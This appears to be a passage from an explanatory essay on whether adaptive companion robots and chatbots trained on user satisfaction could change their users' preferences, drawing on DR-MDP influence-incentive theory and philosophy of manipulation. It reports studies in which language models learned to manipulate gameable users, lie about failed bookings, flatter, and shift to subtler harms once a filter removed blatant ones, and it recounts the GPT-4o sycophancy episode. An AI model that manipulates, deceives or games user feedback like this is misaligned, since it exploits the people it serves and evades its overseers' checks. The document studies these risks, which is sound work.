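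Suppose Ada's robot adapts to her and logs what it suggests, when and how. Another participant, Ben, gets a robot that makes the same suggestions on the same schedule, so they reflect Ada's tastes rather than his. Psychologists call this a yoked control. The adaptive and yoked groups would receive the same suggestions equally often, so any difference in how their preferences developed would have to come from the match between the suggestions and the person. A third group with no robot would show how far people's tastes drift without one.

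Researchers would measure preferences before the robots arrived and again after six months, using real choices made away from the robot. For example, a caller who did not know which group Ada was in might phone her at breakfast and offer her either a place in a walking group or a month of a television channel. The caller should also offer choices that the robot has never mentioned, to find out how far any change in her preferences spreads.

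Comparing Ada with Ben could still mislead the researchers in one way, which resembles the flaw that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments. Suppose Ada has always liked television more than her first answers happened to show. Her robot would discover this and offer more television, and her later answers would reveal it too. She would seem to have moved towards her robot's suggestions although nothing about her had changed. Ben would show no such pattern, because his robot's suggestions have nothing to do with his tastes, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that Ada's robot had changed her preferences.

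They could avoid this by giving each adaptive robot a slight bias towards one of two harmless options, such as music or radio plays, and choosing the option at random. The replaying robot would copy the bias along with everything else. Because the bias would be unrelated to anyone's existing tastes, a shift towards the favoured option would be real. They could then test whether the shift was larger in people whose robot had also adapted to them.

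The researchers would then take the robots away and repeat the measurements one and three months later. If Ada went back to her old choices, the robot had probably influenced them through convenience or habit. If her choices stayed changed, her preferences might have changed too. For a choice that involves walking, though, the researchers would first have to rule out that she had become less fit.

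Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the robot studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is 100 per group for an effect of 0.4, which is about the size of the effect that choosing something has on people's preferences in laboratory studies, and 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. With 20 per group, as in the studies by Park and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, an effect would have to be about 0.9 to have the same chance of being detected.

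Two groups of 400 people would need 800 robots. At ElliQ's subscription price, these would cost about $390,000 for six months, excluding wages and reprogramming. Kirk and colleagues recruited far more than 800 people, but they did not have to deliver anything to participants' homes.

Ben may lose interest in a robot that keeps suggesting things he dislikes. The two groups would then differ in how much they used their robots as well as in how well the suggestions fitted. The researchers could record each person's use and compare pairs who used their robots about equally, but people who keep using a robot whose suggestions don't suit them are probably unusual, so this correction would be imperfect. It might also remove part of the effect they want to measure, because personalisation could change people partly by keeping them using the robot long enough for other influences to work.

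Participants would have to agree to an experiment that might change their tastes, and then to give up a robot they may have grown attached to. Meng and colleagues warned families that a child might miss the robot, asked them to watch for lasting distress, and let them pause if it occurred. One family said their child asked where the robot was a few times and adapted after about a week. An older person who lives alone might find losing the robot harder.

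## Why might a robot trained to satisfy its user end up changing the user?

Nobody has yet run an experiment that could show an adaptive robot changing its user's tastes, but there is a theoretical reason to expect some robots to do it. Engineers who want a robot to satisfy its user can give it a score that rises with her satisfaction. The robot can then raise its score either by serving her better or by making her easier to satisfy.

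The choice formula used earlier can quantify Franklin and Ashton's worry about robots that make people more predictable. If Ada prefers the walk by 1 unit, she walks on 73% of evenings, so a robot that earns a point for each correct prediction can expect to be right at most 73% of the time, however good its user model. If the robot changed her preference so that she favored television by 2 units, it would be right 88% of the time and earn about 15 more points every 100 evenings. An equally strong preference for walking would earn the same number of points, so this score rewards strong preferences of any kind.

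### How television comes out ahead

Now suppose that the score measures how satisfied Ada is with each evening, and that she accepts whatever the robot suggests. When she is active, a walk scores 6 and television 2. When she is settled, television scores 9 and a walk 1. Television makes her settled the next day, and a walk makes her active. She starts out active.

If the robot suggests a walk every evening, it earns 6H points over H evenings. If it always suggests television, it earns 2 points on the first evening and 9 on each later one, for a total of 9H − 7.

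| Evenings (H) | Always walking | Always television | Always television, scored by Ada as she was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 29 | 8 |
| 30 | 180 | 263 | 60 |

The first evening of television earns the robot 4 points fewer than a walk, and each later one earns it 3 more, so television has the higher total from the third evening on. Mixing the two does not help. A walk followed by two evenings of television, for example, earns 17. The robot's best plan depends on its horizon, the number of future steps whose reward it takes into account. It should suggest walks if its horizon is one or two evenings, and television from the start if its horizon is three or more.

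Nobody has lied to Ada, and the scores are accurate. By the second evening, she enjoys television more than she ever enjoyed the walk. But by her original preferences, three evenings of television are worth only 6 points, while three walks are worth 18.

### A model in which the user can change

Engineers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended it to people whose reward functions can change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

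M = (S, Θ, A, T, Rθ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Ada's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the outside world | Only one, since nothing outside her changes |
| Θ | The possible states of the person's mind, each written θ | Active and settled |
| A | The system's possible actions | Suggest a walk, suggest television, or do nothing |
| T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | The probability that action a leads to the new world state s′ and the new state of mind θ′ | Television makes her settled, a walk makes her active |
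| Rθ(s, a, s′) | The reward for a step, as a person in state θ would judge it | 6 and 2 when active, 1 and 9 when settled |

In this model, θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how she judges an outcome, including her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate such influences from preferences. A system can therefore influence θ without changing a preference. If "settled" only means that Ada is sleepy after a late film, she may still like walking as much as before.

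As the comparison case without the robot, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system does nothing. (A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions.) The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind under that policy:

P(θ₁, θ₂, … given π₀)

A policy influences the person if it makes these probabilities different. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under that objective, π\*, does so:

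P(θ₁, θ₂, … given π\*) ≠ P(θ₁, θ₂, … given π₀)

Suppose Ada, left to herself, does whatever she likes better that day. She starts out active, so she walks and stays active. A robot that always suggests the walk leaves this sequence unchanged and so has no influence in this sense. A robot that always suggests television changes the sequence to active, settled, settled and so on. If the robot plans for three or more evenings, every best policy starts by suggesting television. After that, the robot can keep suggesting it or do nothing, since settled Ada would choose television anyway. Either way she has become settled, so the satisfaction score creates an influence incentive. The definition requires every best policy to change her because, if even one left her unchanged, the designers could choose it without lowering the score.

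Inaction is harder to define for a real robot. The robot might be silent in the corner, switched off, or never bought, and Ada might develop differently in each case. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is difficult to define in practice, and argue that designers should be especially careful where it is.

In one of their examples, behaviour changes preference in the way Franklin and Ashton describe. A person and a robot make soup together in the video game *Overcooked*. The person wants a high score, but she also enjoys some jobs more than others. Her liking for carrying onions is θ, a number from 0 to 1, and her liking for carrying plates is 1 − θ. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate she delivers halves θ, so she comes to like whatever she does.

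Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves carrying onions can get 3 points of enjoyment from it, while someone who loves carrying plates can get only 1. If the player starts with θ = 0, a robot that maximises her enjoyment has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. After three onions, θ is 0.875. The robot has changed her taste by getting in her way, without any persuasion. This is a thought experiment, though, and it assumes that doing a job makes people like it.

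### Which Ada should the robot satisfy?

As long as Ada is active, she would want the robot to suggest a walk every evening. Once she is settled, she would want television every evening. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous. In symbols, no single policy π maximises the expected total

Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

for every θ in Θ, where Σ means adding up over all the steps t within the horizon.

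The calculation in which television won settled the matter by scoring each evening according to how Ada felt at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The only difference is the small t after θ, which lets the judge change from one evening to the next. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time implicitly use this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

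If we call television the right answer because 9 is more than 6 and Ada will be happier, we assume that a point means the same to active Ada as to settled Ada, and that we can judge a stretch of someone's life by adding up its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Ada may just score more generously when she is settled.

Letting active Ada object more strongly would not help. For walks to beat television over 30 evenings, she would have to score the first evening of television below −81, and lower still over a longer period. Settled Ada could raise her own scores in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and point out that the two selves could keep answering each other with more extreme scores forever.

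Nothing in the model distinguishes good influence from bad, either. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first piece of conspiracy content at −100, but once he believes in it, he scores each further piece at 100. With a horizon of more than two steps, the real-time reward favours converting him. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana off the sofa. She hates the first nudge but wants more once she is energised. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people who object to the change in Bob would approve of the change in her.

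So the designer has to decide which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran agree that the right behaviour is undetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. They add that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

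### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their theorem covers a finite DR-MDP with two possible reward functions and no randomness, in which the system can change the person once and cannot change her back. If the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn after changing her is greater than the highest it can earn without ever changing her, then with a long enough horizon, maximising real-time reward will require changing her.

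This is because the system takes a loss only once, when it changes her, but gains for as long as she stays changed. In Ada's case, the long-run averages are 9 for television and 6 for walks. Television's lead after H evenings is 3H − 7, which is negative at first but grows without limit. The theorem does not strictly cover her, because a walk makes her active again, but the direct calculation gives the same result.

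How far ahead a robot must plan to benefit from changing its user depends on how quickly people change. It is unrealistic for Ada to change after a single evening, so suppose she becomes settled only after 30 evenings of television in a row. The robot would lose 120 points over those evenings and need another 40 evenings to recover them. Television would be the better choice only for a robot that planned more than 70 evenings ahead.

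Short planning horizons can prevent some kinds of harmful influence but encourage others. A system that plans only a few steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes months, and it has no reason to make a sacrifice now for a gain it does not count. But it can still learn kinds of influence that bring an immediate reward and do their damage later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but disappoints the reader, who then trusts the recommendations less and gets less out of them. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will count the lost trust and avoid it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

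Ada's robot could use a similar trick. Suppose it can either simply invite her for a walk, which scores 6 as before, or tell her that the neighbour has exciting news. The false promise scores 7 because she sets out in high spirits. But there is no news, and from then on she distrusts the robot so much that no evening scores more than 3.

With a horizon of one evening, the robot should lie, because 7 points is more than 6. With a horizon of two, its best plan is to invite her plainly tonight and lie tomorrow, for 13 points. If it makes a new two-evening plan every evening, it will keep postponing the lie and never tell it. With a horizon of three, television is again the best plan, with 20 points against 19 for two plain invitations and a lie.

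A horizon of two evenings therefore avoids both the lie and the television, but only because of the numbers in this example. If active Ada gave television 5 points instead of 2, television would also score higher over two evenings, by 14 points to 13, and no horizon would avoid both. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, where a longer horizon may remove clickbait but make it worthwhile to get users addicted. They also constructed a case in which influence is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and a deliberately contrived one in which it is worthwhile for every odd horizon and no even one.

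### Incentives without intentions

A robot can have an incentive to change its user without intending to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. The paper treats intent separately, as requiring something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect the system's objective.

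Suppose a company tries a hundred slightly different versions of its robot for a month each and keeps the ones with the most satisfied users. In the example, a version that always suggests television scores 263 points and one that always suggests walks scores 180, so the company will keep the television version. None of the robots had to represent Ada's tastes, let alone plan to change them, and the company may not know why its users are happier.

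An incentive also does not guarantee the behaviour. The 2023 paper lists several reasons a system might never act on one, including too little data, too little training and a lack of ability. If Ada's robot never suggests television two evenings in a row during training, it will not learn that the second evening scores 9.

The definition in the DR-MDP paper is wider still because it includes side effects. For example, a robot scored only on saving battery power might always suggest television because seeing Ada to the door uses more electricity. Every best policy would then change her, even though the score does not depend on her satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues chose this definition because side effects on people can be harmful.

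An assistant could even hold a user's preferences in place without maximising any reward. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. (Franklin is the same Matija Franklin, now at Google DeepMind.) The assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user, and the assistant's influence pulls the user a fraction α of the way towards the estimate:

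new M = M + λ(V − M)

pull on V = α(M − V)

Suppose Ada's liking for walks has just risen from 0 to 10 but her assistant's estimate is still 0. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the assistant pulls her liking down by 2 points while its estimate rises by only 1. In the model, friends, chance and experience also affect people's values. In simulations, assistants that had a strong influence but did not adapt could keep people attached to values that no longer suited their circumstances. The model assumes that assistants pull people's values towards their estimates, so the simulations don't show that real assistants do this.

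Tomašev and colleagues separately warn that assistants might acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable. Franklin and Ashton made a similar point about robots four years earlier.

### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. A language model, in most settings also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers adjusted the model being tested to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

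The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. As a therapist, it encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. As a booking assistant, when its booking tool failed, it either claimed to have bought the ticket or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked its opinion on politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views. When they asked whether to do something risky, it left out the dangers, and many more of them went ahead.

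In the therapy setting, which matters most for personalisation, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still treating nearly everyone else properly. It relied on background information, which typically described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the descriptions left this out. A companion robot's user model could contain many more such clues.

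Because the model treated most users well, standard tests did little to reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of it. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped lying about tickets but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

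These users rated the model as the researchers had designed them to. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real people to give such ratings, which is plausible. But the experiment does not test the theorem about long horizons, because the model learned from conversations of only one or two turns. If anything, it confirms that short horizons are not safe. Attempts to train it on conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

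The model also did not have to change what its users wanted. It mostly exploited weaknesses they already had or hid facts from them. The setting with risky actions is closest to Ada's case, because the model influenced what users did and their experience then affected their later ratings. But the researchers had arranged for users to enjoy the risky action, a set-up they call unrealistic. The study is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce a system that exploits people, but not that such a system will change their tastes.

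*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a similar advice setting, with messages edited to make users sound as if they mainly wanted agreement. Safety training reduced the harmful behaviour that models learned in some settings and increased it in others, depending on how the researchers had designed the setting. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safety-trained model will resist a bad incentive. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied language models competing for simulated audiences, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up. Simulations may therefore overstate the problem. But although Ada could ask her neighbour whether there was any news, she has no similar way to check whether she would have been happier on a walk.

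### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the doubts of some of its expert testers. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

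In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible response to flattery, which works rather like clickbait. But in Ada's case, long-term satisfaction is the score that favours television. If someone asked her after a month whether she was happy with her robot, her answer would reflect the preferences she had settled into by then.

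In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), another language model learned from the "Love" reactions that users gave its messages. It began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", because similar messages had earned such reactions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the researchers gave the reactions moderate weight, and to 2.8% when they gave them heavy weight. This was an easy way for the model to earn approval, and it didn't require changing anyone's preferences.

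Meta has trained chatbot characters for engagement on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared eight of them with a baseline for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

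The main reward came from a model of paid annotators' judgements about which reply was more engaging. Meta also predicted what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found this behavioural data noisy. They used only the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions, and only to select training examples. They say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that directly maximises a reward.

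This training nominally has a short horizon, because the reward model scores one reply at a time, but engineers who keep the versions that do best over a week also select for effects that take a week to appear. Carroll and colleagues likewise caution that it is often hard to tell whether a system is optimizing only for the short term. Engineers cannot tell from the engagement figures whether users came to want something new or just got more of what they already liked.

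### Do social robots learn this way?

This evidence comes from chatbots, so it does not establish that any social robot on the market learns by maximising its user's satisfaction or engagement, or which signal such a robot would use. Franklin and Ashton do not name a product either. ElliQ is meant to learn which approach works best on its user, so it presumably treats her responses as feedback of some kind. But a robot could do this by counting how often each wording got a yes, without planning beyond the next suggestion.

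In the example, a robot with such a tally would not lead an active Ada to television, because the first evening scores too low. It would quickly learn to promise her exciting news. Knowing which risk a real robot poses requires knowing what its maker counts as success and over what period. The robot could behave differently depending on whether it is rewarded when Ada accepts a suggestion, talks with it for an hour or reaches a goal she set for herself.

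A robot that talks through an existing language model can also pick up such habits from the model, whose own training may have rewarded them. If that training made the model flattering, Ada's robot may flatter her too, even if the robot's maker never scored the robot's behavior.

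## When does changing someone's preferences become manipulation?

People change one another's preferences all the time, usually without doing anything wrong. A music teacher gives a pupil a taste for Bach, and a therapist helps a man who fears crowds want to go out again. Ada may like evening walks only because her neighbour once talked her into trying one. Changing what someone wants is therefore not enough to make a person or a robot manipulative.

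Some researchers have used definitions nearly this broad. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems cites one study that equated manipulation with any significant change in preference, and others that counted all intentional influence. They object that such a broad definition would cover a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the program can only help pupils by influencing them.

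Influence is everywhere, but that does not excuse all of it. A robot that offers Ada a walk or television has to mention one of them first, and its designers might argue that they may as well pick the order that suits them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counters this kind of argument with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not allow a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival out just as the doors close.

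### Influence that bypasses judgement or stays hidden

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative if it does too little to engage their ability to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation is a matter of degree, ranging from road signs warning of deer, which are clearly not manipulative, to subliminal advertisements, which clearly are. Sunstein deliberately leaves open how much reflection is enough, because some decisions deserve more thought than others. For example, playing a cheerful tune may be a good way to get Ada to start her stretching exercises but a poor way to get her to sign a contract.

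The usual objection is that a great deal of harmless influence bypasses reflection. People dress up for a first date to make an impression, and anti-smoking campaigns show frightening pictures to people who already know the facts. Sunstein raises a harder problem in a footnote and leaves it open. We don't normally deliberate about whether we like a food or find someone attractive, so it is unclear whether a friend who changes such a liking with vivid pictures instead of arguments has manipulated us. This matters a good deal for companion robots, because Ada did not reason her way into enjoying a television serial, and she would not have reasoned her way into enjoying walks either.

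Manipulation can also be defined by what the person knows. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. This distinguishes manipulation from openly persuading someone with reasons or coercing her by taking away her options. It also explains why people who discover they have been manipulated feel like puppets. A manipulator may lie, but can also exploit a person's desires or the way the order of her options affects her choice.

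People can be manipulated even when they see how someone is trying to influence them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel guilty. Janice can see what he is doing, but she cancels. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert named Zaire notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

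Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. They count this as attempted manipulation only, because a person who knows about an influence can allow for it when she decides. Klenk replies that whether Janice's father manipulated her should depend on what he did, not on whether she noticed. If victims could undo manipulation by noticing it, we might blame them for being inattentive, and governments might educate users instead of restraining companies.

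Knowing that a robot is influencing them helps some people resist, as it helped the drivers who found ways around the robot car. But knowing is not always enough, since Ada can know that the robot switched the screen on and still sit down in front of it.

It is also unclear what a person would have to know for a robot's influence to count as open. Carroll and colleagues point out that she might not know how a system makes decisions, how its makers trained it, or even that it is operating. Ada knows that her robot makes suggestions, but she may not know that it has learned to make them just after her daughter calls. The robot's makers may not know this either, if it learned the timing from its own data. Asking Ada whether she has noticed any influence would not settle the matter, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

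Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of hidden influence is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Showing that Ada's robot once tricked her would not show that she had lost the capacity to make her own decisions.

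### The user's reasons and the maker's interests

Klenk's own definition of manipulation does not require secrecy. Under this definition, a manipulator uses a certain method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. To apply the definition, we can ask whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

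Suppose Ada's robot tells her that it is dry outside and her neighbour is free. If the robot chose these words because they explain why tonight would be a good night for a walk, it has not manipulated her. But it has manipulated her if it chose them because a tally showed that they get the most acceptances, even though they are true and helpful. Klenk compares the second case to a politician who uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win votes.

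Robots may not have aims in the ordinary sense, so Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, restates the definition in terms of function. For example, the function of YouTube's system for choosing the next video is to keep people watching, whatever its engineers intended, and showing viewers a reason to watch plays no part in its choice. Klenk also replaces the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators take great care over their methods.

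This broad definition includes most advertising, and parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining why she should put her shoes on. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is often permissible, so we need a separate moral theory to determine when it is wrong. That is consistent, but it means that calling Ada's robot manipulative would not by itself be a criticism. Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation because they cannot grasp what a reason is. This was a fair description of a recommendation feed, but a robot that runs on a language model can explain to Ada why a walk would do her good. Whether it does so to help her understand the reason depends on what its training rewarded.

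Andriella and colleagues call a robot manipulative if it steers users by exploiting how they think and feel, mainly to serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the user's "reflective interests", meaning what matters to her when she thinks about it. They consider influence acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and leaves her room for an informed refusal. They give the example of a rehabilitation robot that avoids hard but necessary exercises because easier ones keep the patient engaged. The patient may like this robot better than a stricter one, and engagement figures can't be used to detect the manipulation because they rise when it works.

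If manipulation has to serve the manipulator's interests, it is hard to explain what is wrong with using manipulative tactics for someone's own good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to return, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend serves her interests and her considered decision. Most people would probably forgive him, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to stop her.

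The company's interests and the user's also overlap. A company that sells a companion robot by subscription earns more when its users are content, so nearly everything the robot does serves both. To decide whether the robot mainly serves the company or Ada, we need to know what Ada would want on reflection, and the robot may be changing that too.

### Whether a learning system can intend anything

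Instead of choosing one definition, Carroll and colleagues identify four features that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A robot whose training gives it an incentive to manipulate may never act on it. Manipulation is also possible without such an incentive, since a robot that has learned nothing could in principle arrive at a manipulative routine by chance. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives important because they expect many manipulative behaviours to come from them, and because designers can change them.

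Harm is difficult to measure because it requires a comparison. If we compare Ada with the person she was before the robot arrived, every change looks like damage, even learning to play chess. If we compare her with the person she would have become without it, we have to guess how she would have developed, and she might have become lonely. Somebody must also decide which differences are bad. Harm also can't fully explain what makes a change manipulative, since the friend in the encyclopedia's example did no harm.

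A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also covers accidents. A robot that tries out remarks at random while learning may say something cruel that happens to keep Ada indoors, and never repeat it. But a definition that includes intent requires a way to tell whether a learning system has any. Under a definition Ashton adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

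In the earlier example, one robot scores Ada's satisfaction each evening and plans at least three evenings ahead. It meets all four conditions if its user model records whether she is active or settled. It could have suggested a walk instead of television, it can observe the change in her through that record, it predicts that television will make her settled, and it earns more points once she is. A robot that only counts which suggestions she accepts does not predict her tastes, so it does not foresee the change, even if she ends up on the sofa just as often.

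Engineers can check a system for foresight only if they can find its predictions. The planning robot would store its predictions explicitly in its model. In a language model, or a robot that learns which actions earn reward without modelling their consequences, any predictions are implicit in the network and hard to extract.

Carroll and colleagues describe a possible way round this, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, which is to test whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In a simulation, engineers could stop television from making Ada settled. Thirty evenings of television would then earn the robot only 60 points, compared with 180 for walks. If the robot switched to walks after learning this, it had been suggesting television because of its effect on her. If it kept suggesting television, it had probably not been doing so in order to change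 her. This test shows what the robot's behaviour depends on, which is less than most people mean by intention, but engineers could measure it.

Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a full intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, thinks it is enough that someone intends to achieve an aim and is reckless about how they do so. This standard fits a company better than a robot. If a company wants users to accept more of its robot's suggestions, knows that these might change users' tastes, and never checks whether they do, it is reckless even if the robot intends nothing.

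### What Ada wants to want

None of these definitions gives the user much say in which changes are acceptable. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, someone notices a racist reaction in himself and wishes he did not have it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys but wishes she did not. Ada's serial may be a guilty pleasure too, but she might still want to keep her taste for it, since people can be fond of their guilty pleasures. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

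Meta-preferences help to separate welcome from unwelcome changes. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably thank a system that brought this about. They add that it would also be bad for a system to stop someone from acquiring a taste she wants. Designing a robot to keep Ada's preferences as they were on the day it arrived would therefore not be a safe or neutral choice.

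People also have preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences may be formed or changed. Ada might be glad to come to love opera by going with her neighbour, but object if the robot got her to love it by playing on her fear of being alone.

Franklin and colleagues use these two ideas to distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They say there is strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's best interests and help her towards her own goals. The first criterion is circular as part of a definition of manipulation, so a definition has to rest on the other two. They also draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves a person unable to understand correctly why she has a preference. On this view, learning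 and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not.

Colburn's test is attractive because it does not depend on whether Ada approves, but it may be too strict. If Ariely and Norton are right that people overlook the circumstances behind their choices and then infer a liking from those choices, many ordinary tastes would fail the test, because few people could correctly explain why they prefer, for example, the coffee they buy.

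Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation will change someone's preferences and ask whether she is comfortable with that, much as film classifications warn audiences before they watch. Nobody can yet predict such changes with any confidence for companion robots. An honest robot could tell Ada only that she might come to like television more if she watches it every night, and she probably knows that already.

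### If the robot changes her standards too

Even a perfect prediction would not completely solve the problem. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system that has to respect meta-preferences could try to change those instead.

Suppose that in October Ada enjoys walking and wants to remain someone who walks. Over the winter, her robot often tells her she has earned a rest and praises her for knowing how to enjoy a quiet evening. By April she likes television and is glad that she does. The robot now asks whether she minds becoming even fonder of television, and she sincerely says no. The robot has her consent and has respected her current meta-preference, but only because it produced that meta-preference. Asking what she prefers her meta-preferences to be would not help, since the robot could have influenced that too.

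Ashton and Franklin note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, while a serious illness may change both. But a robot that talks to Ada many times a day for years has much longer to influence her than a restaurant does.

Another solution would be to hold the robot to the wishes Ada recorded in October, so that it has no incentive to alter her standards. But people have good reasons to revise their standards. If Ada's neighbour dies in January, Ada may decide that walking no longer means to her what it did, and it would be cruel for the robot to keep reminding her of her October wishes.

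Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their meta-preferences in advance, then asking after a change whether they approve of it. They call this a good starting point but note that philosophers dispute whether we can compare a person's different selves. Two older arguments show why approval after a change cannot settle whether it was manipulation.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. People often stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing why, and Elster called the result an adaptive preference. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. Suppose the neighbour stops calling because Ada keeps declining, and Ada then says that she never much cared for walks. She means it, and she may be quite content. But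 if she is content without walks only because they are no longer available, her contentment does not show that she lost nothing. If the neighbour called again and Ada still chose television, sour grapes would be a less likely explanation.

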